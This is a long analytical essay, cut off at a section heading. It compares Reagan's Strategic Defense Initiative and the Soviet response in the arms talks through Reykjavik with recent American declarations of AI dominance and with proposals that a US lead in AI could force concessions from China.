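# What the Strategic Defense Initiative suggests about announcing ambitious AI goals to rivals

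## The 1983 announcement and today's declarations about AI

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on defence against ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan announced the idea on television on 23 March 1983, and newspapers soon called it "star wars". The programme never produced the shield he described. According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 1993 audit for Congress, the government had spent $30.4 billion on missile defence since 1985. In 1991 the government cut its aim from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping limited strikes.

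People still argue about SDI because the Soviet Union ceased to exist less than nine years after the United States publicly announced that it meant to have a defense it did not know how to build. Some historians connect the two events, while others think SDI mostly got in the way of arms control. The argument is relevant again because American officials now make public declarations about artificial intelligence, some of which, like Reagan's, concern things nobody has yet built. If a state declares that it will dominate AI, or that it will build a machine able to do any mental work a person can do, its rival could give ground, try to build the same thing faster, or look for a cheap way to make the announced system less valuable. The Soviet response to SDI is one of the few responses to such an announcement that historians can study using some of the rival's own papers.

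### What Reagan announced, and what existed

Reagan's *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983) is more careful than its reputation suggests. He asked American scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete", but he also said that the work would take "years, probably decades" and might not be complete by the end of the century. That night he ordered only an effort to define a long-term research programme. He promised to keep to the 1972 treaty with Moscow that restricted missile defences, and he said that the United States sought "neither military superiority nor political advantage". He also acknowledged that a country with both a shield and offensive missiles might look aggressive.

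Very little hardware existed to support the speech. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, describes what had been built. The United States had built one defensive site, Safeguard, and shut it in 1976 because it did too little for its cost. The Soviet Union kept a comparable system around Moscow, the only one then operating anywhere. Both used radar-guided interceptors with nuclear warheads. Reagan's programme turned from that fairly well-understood equipment to non-nuclear devices, which the Office of Technology Assessment called "much more speculative but potentially more powerful".

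The programme took a year to set up. Two days after the speech, Reagan issued a directive, *Eliminating The Threat From Ballistic Missiles* (1983, Reagan Library), which ordered officials to define a research plan and study what role defences might play. One of the resulting studies, the Fletcher Study, advised the government to find out whether the technology was feasible before developing a system. On 6 January 1984 Reagan signed the founding directive, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative*. It ruled out any decision on engineering design until after a demonstration effort, and it instructed officials to keep their public statements "low key", although Reagan had announced the goal on television ten months earlier. In late March, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger named Lieutenant General James Abrahamson to run the programme, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*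 (1984) reported. Accounts of the programme's new home, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, date its creation to March or April 1984.

SDI's early funding lagged behind the rhetoric. According to the Pentagon's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), also in the Reagan Library, the technical study recommended $2,385 million for the first year, the Pentagon asked for $1,777 million and Congress agreed to $1,400 million. The report describes SDI as research to inform a decision in the early 1990s and states, "It is not a program to deploy those systems."

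The Office of Technology Assessment thought Soviet planners might not believe that sentence. It pointed out that two research programmes with similar technical content can have very different consequences if they are perceived to have different purposes. It also warned that vigorous research could lead Moscow to infer that the United States intended to deploy, and to move first. On this view, the publicity had effects separate from those of the research itself.

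### Why a shield can threaten the other side

In 1983, each superpower relied on retaliation to deter the other. In theory, neither would attack, because the victim would always have enough weapons left to destroy the attacker. A missile defence, though seemingly harmless, could undermine this deterrence, because a country could strike first and then use the defence to stop the weapons its rival had left.

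Take an invented case. A country owns 1,000 warheads, and its rival has a rather poor defence that can stop 150 of them. If the country fires everything, 850 get through and the defence has made almost no difference. Now let the rival strike first and destroy 800 of the warheads on the ground. The country retaliates with the 200 it has left, the same poor defence stops 150, and 50 arrive. A system that is useless against a full attack is quite good against what remains after a first strike. The 80 per cent loss is not a fanciful figure for land-based missiles, either: the Pentagon estimated in 1985 that one type of Soviet missile could destroy that share of the American Minuteman force in its silos. (Submarines and bombers would have survived, which is one reason many analysts thought such a strike irrational.)

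The Soviet leadership immediately accused Washington of trying to take away its ability to retaliate, according to *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of Soviet internal documents by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences, judging that Moscow would have little confidence in its interceptors against a full American attack but would value them against a weakened one. This endangers both sides, because a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

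The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 dealt with this problem by keeping defences small. Each side could deploy only one specified fixed, land-based system. The treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers. It did not ban laboratory research, and the Reagan administration said that all SDI work would stop short of field-testing a prototype. Officials were soon arguing over "narrow" and "broad" readings of what the treaty allowed. The State Department's *Preface* to its volume of SDI documents places this dispute at the centre of policy in 1985. Full-scale engineering of the defences Reagan had in mind would clearly have broken the treaty, as the Office of Technology Assessment noted, so his promise to comply could hold only while SDI remained research.

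### What American officials have declared about AI

One recent American declaration names a capability as plainly as Reagan did. On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the commission defines AGI as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains. But the commission only advises Congress and has no power to start the project.

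The executive branch has mostly talked about leading in AI. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose aims the House Republican Policy Committee summarises as faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The most concrete promise from the plan cited in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) is that the government would lead the creation of the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), placed America in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. The order launched a scientific programme under the Department of Energy with a much more modest goal than dominance. *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission'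 to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives that goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

The Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in January 2026, and the White House followed with a National AI Legislative Framework on 20 March. The most widely repeated phrase comes from the framework. In a passage that Niall Ferguson (2026) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the White House said Congress should make sure that state laws do not obstruct the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The passage was addressed to Congress and concerned the states' regulatory power, but Beijing can read it too. Two months later, Trump moved from stating an aim to claiming a lead. When asked why he had postponed an order on government review of new AI models, he told reporters, "we're leading China."

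Other statements promise spending without specifying what the resulting AI will be able to do. The day after he took office in January 2025, Trump announced his support for Stargate, a private venture to build data centres. Its investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025).

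In 1983 Reagan named a capability and said he sought no advantage from it, while the later White House statements on AI claim an advantage without specifying a capability. This makes them harder for a rival to assess. Shortly after Reagan's speech, a Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov could examine beam weapons and conclude that prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Chinese analysts can't make a similar estimate for "global AI dominance", so they would have to examine chips, power stations and working models instead.

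SDI is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project for a goal that a government announces years ahead of time. American officials and advisers prefer to compare AI to the Manhattan Project, but the project was a wartime secret, and the world learned of the bomb when the United States used it.

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, might neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, for example through cyberattacks. If so, an American project to build it would raise the same fear among rivals that the proposed missile shield raised in Moscow. This is a more serious reason for the comparison than the resemblance between speeches, though it does not apply to declarations about datasets or research productivity, which carry no such threat. The commentary draws a parallel with the atomic bomb and does not discuss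 SDI, and its premise about what superintelligence could do is still conjecture.

### The responses a rival can choose

A capability announcement is a public statement that a state intends to acquire a capability it does not yet have. Reagan's speech is a clear example. A demonstration shows the rival a capability that already works. The two are easy to confuse because a test can demonstrate one part of a system while the whole remains an ambition. The Homing Overlay Experiment, an American test from the early SDI period, showed that an interceptor could hit a target warhead, but it proved very little about whether a shield could stop thousands of warheads with decoys among them.

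A rival makes a concession when it expects to lose the competition and so gives up something it would otherwise have kept. Supporters of SDI said as early as 1985 that the programme had produced a concession by bringing the Soviet Union back to the arms talks it had walked out of in 1983. Critics replied that Moscow already regretted the walkout and used SDI as a face-saving excuse to return.

Racing means starting or speeding up a programme to obtain the same capability. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved research towards a layered missile defence of its own, with parts on the ground and in space, so that by 1995 it would have the technical base to build one if it decided to.

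A countermeasure lowers the value of the announced capability without matching it. In 1987 the Soviet government approved programmes to help its missiles get through an American defence and to attack the satellites on which the defence would depend. Ideas for getting through included shorter engine burns and better decoys.

A government can make more than one of these choices. The same Soviet government made the last two decisions two years apart, both about the same American programme.

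### Why historians still disagree

Podvig sets out the two main positions. In the first, SDI confronted Soviet leaders with a technological contest their economy could not sustain, which pushed them into concessions and finally defeat. In the second, the decisive changes came from inside the Soviet Union, and American policy influenced them without causing them. The diplomatic record can support either position. Moscow made SDI a central issue at the 1985 and 1986 summits, as one would expect if Soviet leaders were frightened, but in 1987 it dropped its objections and signed a major treaty.

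Memoirs do not settle how SDI affected Soviet policy. Soviet officials usually insisted that they saw the limits of SDI early and never changed a policy because of it, while admitting that it caused their leaders serious concern. Podvig instead uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee, who kept copies of official documents and notes taken at the time. Podvig concludes that, on balance, SDI affected Soviet policy but did not bring the end of the Cold War any closer. Kataev's papers are probably the best evidence available on which weapons programmes Moscow started, and when. Because they concern the defence industry, they are weaker evidence of what Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, privately feared, and the argument that SDI brought victory is largely about those fears.

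The United States also began deploying missiles in Europe in late 1983 and was modernising its own nuclear forces throughout this period. Podvig writes that Moscow saw SDI and these other steps as one coordinated attempt to change the balance, which makes it hard to say how much SDI alone influenced any later Soviet decision.

The timing of the Soviet response makes it hard to draw a lesson from SDI about announcements in particular. The speech by itself drew a denunciation and some technical studies from the Soviet Union. Podvig examined the agenda of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission for the third quarter of 1983, which began a little over three months after the speech. None of the roughly 20 meetings dealt with anything he could link to the American initiative. Soviet military and industrial estimates did not specifically take SDI into account until about 1985, when the United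 States already had a founding directive, a general in charge and $1.4 billion in the budget.

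## The case that declared superiority makes a rival concede

People who credit SDI with winning the Cold War are also claiming that a leader can win concessions by announcing a contest its rival cannot win, perhaps years before the leader has anything to deploy. Several prominent American writers on AI now reason similarly about China.

### What supporters claim for SDI

Peter Schweizer made a well-known version of the argument in his 1994 book *Victory*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, also titled *Victory*, he describes a systematic strategy, begun in 1982, to hasten the Soviet Union's end by attacking its economic and political weaknesses. Schweizer interviewed KGB generals and Politburo members as well as Reagan's advisers. In another review, *How Our Guys Won the Cold War*, Jonathan Kwitny (1994) remarked that most of the American officials and CIA officers Schweizer interviewed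 do not open up easily. Many of them had also run the policy, which gave them a reason to think it had worked.

The strategy assumed that the Soviet economy was weak. The CIA put Soviet output in 1980 at a little under half of America's, but William Casey, who became the agency's director in 1981, concluded that it was nearer one-sixth. By his estimate, the military consumed 33 per cent of Soviet output, rather than the roughly 12 per cent implied by the CIA's figure, so a new arms race would hurt the economy far more. Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, later described the aim as convincing Moscow that it could not afford to keep up, so that it would negotiate.

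SDI suited this aim because it changed what the two sides were competing in. The Soviet Union could build tanks and missiles in enormous numbers, but it was much weaker in the computers and sensors that a space-based defence would need, and bought or stole a good deal of that equipment from the West. Schweizer also reports that Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, supplied documents showing that Soviet military officials thought SDI might be 90 per cent effective.

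The best evidence for the argument comes from Gorbachev. Before he met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he warned of "an arms race that is beyond our strength" and added, "We will lose." Two days after the summit, he told Soviet television viewers that the United States wanted "to exhaust the Soviet Union economically". The historian John Lewis Gaddis went further, writing that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge".

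Gerold Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, quotes both Gaddis and Gorbachev's warning, but he rejects the theory. He was SDI's first chief scientist, and he knew that in 1986 the programme had few technical accomplishments, if any. He compared the idea that it had brought down the Soviet Union to trying to knock over a sumo wrestler with a feather. When an interviewer reminded him that Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, had reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history", Yonas replied that "there was no sting, there was no plan". He thinks the Cold War was ending anyway and that SDI got in the way of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons.

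Gorbachev's words are also less conclusive than they look, because he wanted to cut military spending and a frightening account of American progress helped him argue for cuts. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet military industry and later joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, accused him of using the myth of SDI as "a pretext for getting us to surrender". Baklanov was a bitter opponent, but by his account Gorbachev already wanted to make the concessions.

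Schweizer's claim is more modest than the popular one. American Heritage's *Postscript To The Cold War* (2025) notes that he does not deny that the Soviet Union might well have crumbled without Reagan's help. SDI was only one part of the campaign he describes, in which American officials also restricted technology sales, tried to reduce Soviet gas earnings and secretly supported the Polish trade union Solidarity. McFarlane told Schweizer that in November 1982 Henry Rowen, a senior intelligence official, predicted that the combined burdens would cause the Soviet system to implode within the decade. If McFarlane remembered correctly, that was four months before Reagan announced SDI.

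### The same argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes the boldest version of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each surviving missile.

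Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years. Once it is clear that America will win decisively, he would offer China a deal. He argues that China will have to negotiate because "they'll know they won't win." China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. In return, the United States would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

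In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a similar plan that he calls an "entente". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would share the benefits with a growing group of countries, until even its adversaries would do better to take the same bargain than to keep competing.

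Anthropic published its own version of this argument, *2028*, on 14 May 2026. The paper sets a goal of a 12- to 24-month lead over China by 2028. It describes two imagined futures, and in the one Anthropic prefers, the lead deters aggression and gives Washington "significant leverage" to obtain Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. Anthropic rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, so it expects a continuing advantage in bargaining, whereas Aschenbrenner expects one large settlement. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's policy writing to religious dogma, with unquestioned beliefs and no willingness to consider contrary evidence.

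Schweizer's SDI argument concerns a capability that America had announced but did not possess, whereas these AI proposals rely on something close to a demonstration. Aschenbrenner would make his offer only after the lead had become obvious, and Anthropic wants to restrict China's access to chips first and then bargain from the resulting gap. Even if both are right, it does not follow that Washington can get the same result by declaring an aim of "global AI dominance".

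Neither Aschenbrenner's chapter nor Anthropic's paper mentions SDI, although Aschenbrenner lists "impenetrable missile defense" among the things superintelligence might provide. *Defensa y la nueva guerra fría tecnológica*, a 2026 column in the Spanish newspaper OKdiario, explicitly connects SDI to AI. It presents SDI as part of a strategy of economic attrition that forced Moscow to compete where its planned economy was weak, and then describes the US–China contest over military AI as a new technological cold war. But the column does not predict that China will give way, and it points out that America's lead in AI models is a matter of months.

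### What the rival has to believe

For a declaration of superiority to produce a concession, the rival has to believe it. The rival must also conclude that it cannot match the capability and cannot counter it cheaply. Conceding then has to cost less than waiting or attacking, and the rival has to trust the leader not to exploit the concession. If each of these five premises had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold only about a third of the time. (A small concession, such as returning to talks, requires much less trust than abandoning a weapons programme.)

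There is good evidence that some powerful people in Moscow believed in SDI. Yonas quotes briefings before Reykjavik in which Gorbachev's advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based missile defence. They also told him that the Americans expected a complete system to let through at most 0.1 per cent of attacking missiles. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already had a successful technology.

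Gorbachev's scientific advisers told him nearly the opposite. Yonas suspects that the Soviet weapons industry exaggerated American progress to win money for its own projects, and he wonders whether false technical information planted by the CIA also contributed. If he is right about the industry, belief in the American programme was strongest among people who wanted to build a Soviet one. That motive helps explain why they believed in it, but their belief is poor evidence that a rival who accepts a claim of superiority will concede.

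With AI, rivals can judge working products. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. This is one analyst's reaction, and the Chinese leadership may not share it, but it suggests that a working model can persuade a rival in a way that a slogan might not.

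Ferguson thinks that press reports almost certainly exaggerated the importance of AI in the American strikes on Iran, and that they almost certainly frightened America's adversaries all the same, so an inflated claim can still work. But he also says Trump's public statements are bluffs roughly half the time, and a rival who shares that opinion will discount the next declaration.

### Whether the rival can match or counter the capability

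The case that China cannot keep up is mainly about computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The gap might then keep growing, because developers increasingly use AI to build better AI. Amodei has argued elsewhere that a temporary lead might become durable for this reason, though he was unsure that it would last.

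But China has stayed close so far. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead and says that Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and training models on the outputs of American ones. Aschenbrenner thinks China could make good enough chips, build power stations faster than the United States and steal the most important algorithms from badly protected American laboratories. Both therefore argue that China would fall behind if Washington closed these gaps. China has little reason to concede while it is still using them.

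Bill Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, doubts that either the United States or China will gain a lead large and lasting enough to dominate. He writes that Chinese developers tend to trail American ones by only months, and at a fraction of the cost. He compares the hope of a lasting lead to that of many of the atomic bomb's developers, who expected it to give America an enduring advantage, though the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test.

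A rival that can't match a capability may still be able to counter it. This weakened SDI as a threat, because a missile shield does only one job and an attacker only has to find a way past it or disable it. Baklanov expected the Americans to waste enormous sums on their shield while his engineers prepared weapons to destroy its satellites. Superintelligence looks harder to counter, at least as Aschenbrenner imagines it, because it would improve many weapons at once, and countering the drones would not stop the hacking or the interceptors. But the AI would still run in large data centers that need a great deal of electricity, and proposals such as MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) would have states deter one another by threatening to disable such projects.

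### The price of conceding

A rival that believes it will lose has options besides conceding, such as waiting or attacking the leader's project. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the rival values its present position at 100 and would keep 60 after making a concession. By waiting, it would keep 10 if the project succeeds and all 100 if the project fails. Waiting is then worth 100 minus 90 times the chance of success, so conceding is better only if the rival puts that chance above about 44 per cent. If attacking is worth 40 after allowing for retaliation, conceding is better than attacking, provided that the leader keeps its side of the deal.

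Reagan himself expected his project to take decades, so a Soviet leader who listened to the sceptical scientists could sensibly wait. An announcement about a capability that distant and uncertain has little force by itself. It might still produce a concession if the rival wanted to make it anyway, as Gorbachev perhaps wanted to cut military spending. Such a concession would be easier to obtain, but the announcement would deserve less of the credit for it.

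Aschenbrenner thinks a contest over superintelligence would leave much less time to wait. He expects a short period in which one country is about to pull irreversibly ahead, and he warns that its rivals would have a strong incentive to disable its computing centres before it does. He would offer China a deal partly to avoid such an attack.

A serious problem for the argument is that a very convincing declaration of superiority can persuade a rival to stop waiting without persuading it to concede. In the example, raising the chance of success from 44 to 90 per cent lowers the value of waiting from about 60 to 19 but does not change the values of conceding and attacking.

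### Trusting the winner

In the example, conceding is better than attacking because the rival is confident that it will keep its 60. If the leader might break its promise and leave the rival with 10, conceding is worth 60 minus 50 times the chance of betrayal. At a 40 per cent chance, conceding is worth the same as attacking, and above that it is worth less.

Aschenbrenner's deal includes a guarantee of non-interference, which is meant to solve this problem. He also cites a precedent in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for rules against the spread of the bomb. That bargain persuaded many countries to forgo nuclear weapons, but it never persuaded the Soviet Union, the main rival, to give up its arsenal. Accepting permanent inferiority in AI would be closer to the concession the Soviet Union never made.

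The guarantee is also hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Aschenbrenner considers an early arms control treaty on superintelligence fanciful because the temptation to break out of it and gain a decisive advantage would be too great. A victorious America would be similarly tempted to break its guarantee, and China would have even less power to punish it for doing so. At this point, Situational Awareness appeals to American values and the solemn exercise of leadership. Perhaps American leaders would live up to that appeal, but Beijing would also be staking its independence on their successors.

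Reagan had a similar problem. He wanted to share SDI with the Soviet Union, according to Yonas, but he had no working defence to share, and a rival can check very little about an offer of something that doesn't exist.

Anthropic asks for less than Aschenbrenner does, so its plan requires less trust. China could cooperate on a single safety problem without surrendering its future. But Anthropic also hopes to use American leverage in trade and in strategic competition generally. If the same lead can support demands in all these areas, Chinese officials might reasonably worry that agreeing to the first demand would encourage more.

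### Why Chinese weakness could lead to talks or to a strike

Ferguson's version of the concession argument is perhaps the most interesting, because he applies it to China and then explains how it could go wrong. He writes that in the first Cold War, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces. But he argues that China needs to negotiate about AI now, "precisely because it is behind" and therefore vulnerable to pre-emptive American action.

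The Soviet example alone suggests that a country that is behind will build first and negotiate later. Ferguson concludes otherwise about China because he thinks it may not have time to catch up safely. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949, when only America had the atomic bomb, and thinks China must now fear a disastrous cyberattack on its inferior systems. He also thinks Truman's government showed great restraint in those years and that today's American government shows far less.

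The same fear could lead China to act first. Ferguson warns that Beijing may be considering this, and that the obvious target is Taiwan. The island's chipmaker TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced semiconductors, which are what China most lacks. Instead of invading, China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. Ferguson finds the old threat to destroy the factories after a Chinese takeover unconvincing, because America's own advantage in computing depends on them. He adds that the war with Iran has depleted American stocks of some important weapons.

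Ferguson thinks this crisis is much closer than most experts assume, but he infers the danger from what Xi Jinping could reasonably fear. The Chinese official he cites, state security chief Chen Yixin, called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic national assets. This could reflect anxiety about American AI, but it is little evidence that China has decided to move against Taiwan. China also has many reasons to want Taiwan that are unrelated to chips.

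Ferguson argues that China's weakness gives it a reason to talk if it expects an agreement to make it safer, and a reason to strike if it expects America's advantage to keep growing and thinks Washington will use that advantage. He wants the United States to restrain itself and join China in a regime to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. He says the White House's goal of "global AI dominance" and Anthropic's call for a locked-in lead both give Beijing reason to feel insecure.

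## What the Soviet Union conceded between 1983 and 1987

The arms talks are the best place to test whether SDI made Moscow offer concessions, because both governments kept records of what they offered and demanded. While Soviet leaders sounded most alarmed, they refused to sign anything unless Washington restricted the programme. They did make large concessions in these years, but they made the binding ones in 1987, after they had failed to win any limit on SDI and had stopped insisting on one in part of the talks.

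### Back to the table in 1984

In August 1983, five months after Reagan's speech, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended tests of its own anti-satellite weapons. Podvig traces both steps to older Soviet efforts and to a campaign by scientists who had drafted their appeal before the speech, though the timing makes them look like a quick answer to Reagan. In November the Soviet Union walked out of the talks because the United States had begun to deploy intermediate-range missiles in Europe.

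A year after the walkout, the two governments agreed to hold parallel talks on space weapons, long-range (strategic) weapons and intermediate-range missiles. Moscow offered no significant change to its 1983 positions. It wanted a ban on space weapons before any cut in offensive forces, a demand known as linkage. It got space weapons onto the agenda but did not get the ban, and Podvig thinks Washington conceded more than Moscow in settling the format. He reasons that if stopping SDI had been the Soviet leadership's main concern, it would have offered something in exchange, such as a cut in its missiles.

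That is good evidence that Moscow conceded nothing to restart the talks. It is weaker evidence about why Moscow wanted them, since a worried government can still open with its old demands. The historian Vladislav Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that by the time Gorbachev came to power, the Politburo wanted to resume arms talks and was particularly concerned about SDI and the American missiles in Europe. SDI may well have helped bring the Soviet negotiators back, but they had agreed only to talk.

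### What Kataev's files can show

Podvig also found no sign in Soviet documents that Moscow ever considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI. The documents are the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The collection, now at the Hoover Institution in California, includes memos on the negotiations, details of weapons programmes, extracts from Politburo decisions and notebooks from 1987 and 1988. These are working papers, so they avoid the main weakness of memoirs, which were written by people who already knew how the Cold War had ended. Kataev would also probably have heard of any serious plan to scrap missiles that his industry built.

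Kataev would not necessarily have heard what Gorbachev discussed with a few aides. Before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, senior military and diplomatic officials drafted a negotiating position for Gorbachev. According to the historian David Holloway, Gorbachev rejected it and adopted most of what his aide Anatoly Chernyaev suggested. If Gorbachev did think of his offers as a trade for SDI, Chernyaev's notes are more likely than Kataev's to contain evidence of it.

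Podvig's account of 1984 also relies less on Kataev's papers than one might expect. Podvig cites a memoir by the negotiator Yulii Kvitsinsky and books by other former Soviet officials for the claim that Soviet positions had not changed. These officials had some reason to deny that Reagan had influenced them, but the claim is probably right, because American negotiators would have noticed a new offer.

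### Geneva and the fear of attack from space

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in June he wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing "a new strategic offensive weapon" that could carry out a first strike almost instantly. *The strategic offense initiative?*, by the historian Peter Westwick (2008), argues that this fear was sincere and that most accounts of SDI have missed it. An orbiting laser that could destroy a rising missile might deliver similar energy to the ground, enough to start fires or kill people. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that a Soviet laser system powerful enough for missile defence could burn American cities, taking only minutes for each.

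Physicists who briefed the State Department in 1986 agreed that laser attacks were technically feasible. They thought nuclear weapons would be much more effective, so they saw no need to negotiate separate limits on offensive lasers. Reagan later gave Gorbachev much the same answer, which would reassure only someone who trusted American intentions. Gorbachev had already explained in his letter that he did not judge weapons by intentions: "Any weapon system is evaluated by its capabilities".

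In the autumn of 1985 Moscow proposed halving both sides' strategic weapons if the United States gave up space weapons. Gorbachev pressed his objections to SDI at the Geneva summit that November, convincingly enough that Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, told Shultz the Soviet concern was "not entirely misplaced". Reagan did not limit SDI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Politburo OKs Geneva Summit Work*, Gorbachev came home with a joint statement renouncing nuclear war, and a commentator in Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper, regretted that the two leaders had not agreed to end the arms race.

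At Geneva, fear of SDI made Moscow's terms stricter, but over the next four months Gorbachev began to relax them. In January 1986 he proposed that all countries abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as pure propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. In February Gorbachev told Senator Edward Kennedy that a deal on intermediate-range missiles was possible even without progress in the other talks, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. In March he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He still called the programme dangerous, but he wanted them to overcome their obsession with it.

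### What Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik

Reykjavik provides the strongest evidence that SDI could extract concessions. The American briefing book suggested that the two sides might at best agree on a limit for ballistic missile warheads, between Washington's proposed 5,500 and Moscow's 6,400. Gorbachev instead offered to cut strategic weapons by half across the board. He also offered to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, though not from Asia, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation notes. In return, he wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years, during which the United States could test SDI only in the laboratory.

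His private remarks beforehand sound like those of a leader who expects to lose. In the speech warning of an arms race beyond Soviet strength, quoted by Holloway, Gorbachev also said that by refusing to retreat on "some specific, even very important questions", the Soviet Union would "lose the main thing". The National Review, relaying a translation from the German magazine Der Spiegel, quotes him as telling the Politburo on 8 October, "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished." This quotation is indirect, but it is consistent with the summary of the same meeting by Svetlana Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) in *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of Soviet and American documents on the summit. In their summary, Gorbachev suggested concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on French and British nuclear weapons. Some of his colleagues, including the KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov,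 had warned him not to use the word "concession" in the negotiations.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with Podvig's (2013) claim, in a short article for the anniversary of Reagan's speech, that Soviet leaders at the time of Reykjavik had many bigger worries than the cost of the arms race. He is probably right about the defence officials whose meetings Kataev recorded, because they did not discuss the efficiency of military spending much until late 1987 or 1988. He seems to be wrong about Gorbachev, who was telling the Politburo that the arms race was overloading the economy.

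Podvig has a better argument about what the offers meant. He thinks Gorbachev wanted the cuts for their own sake and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. A Soviet planner would insist on limits to SDI because a smaller arsenal is easier to defend against. In the earlier invented example, a country with 1,000 warheads lost 80 per cent of them in a first strike, and a poor defence stopped 150 of the remaining 200, so 50 landed. If the country first agrees to cut its force to 500, the same 80 per cent loss leaves 100, and the same defence can stop them all. A country can therefore halve its arsenal safely only if the other side's defence stays small or if it has a cheap way to get past that defence. Tying cuts to limits on SDI would have made sense even to a Soviet leader who did not fear SDI as it stood in 1986.

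Podvig adds a domestic motive for Gorbachev's demand that SDI stay in the laboratory. The Soviet defence industry told Gorbachev that he could not accept any cuts while SDI continued, and it was using the American programme to win support for its own. An American promise to stay in the laboratory would have helped him restrain the industry. Podvig infers this motive from the pressure on Gorbachev. It is plausible, but military advice quoted by Yonas gives a less peaceful reason. Gorbachev's advisers wanted to delay American space weapons "to gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country".

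By the last session at Reykjavik, the two sides were close. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan's final offer accepted staying within the ABM Treaty for ten years while both countries continued the "research, development, and testing" it allowed. Gorbachev insisted that testing be confined to the laboratory. His adviser Georgy Arbatov had told the Americans that giving up missiles on both sides while SDI testing continued would require "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan refused Gorbachev's condition, and the meeting ended without an agreement. "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," Reagan wrote in his diary, which Klein quotes in a history of the summit.

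Moscow offered a great deal at Reykjavik but gave up nothing, because it had made every concession conditional on limits to SDI. Shultz had seen that the programme was worth more as a bargaining chip than as a weapon. He had advised Reagan to give the Soviets "the sleeves from our vest" and let them think they had won the overcoat. Yonas, who knew how far the technology had to go, thinks researchers could have kept to the laboratory for a decade without much disruption. If so, Reagan turned down the largest Soviet offer of the period to protect tests that his scientists were mostly not ready to run.

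### Three weeks later

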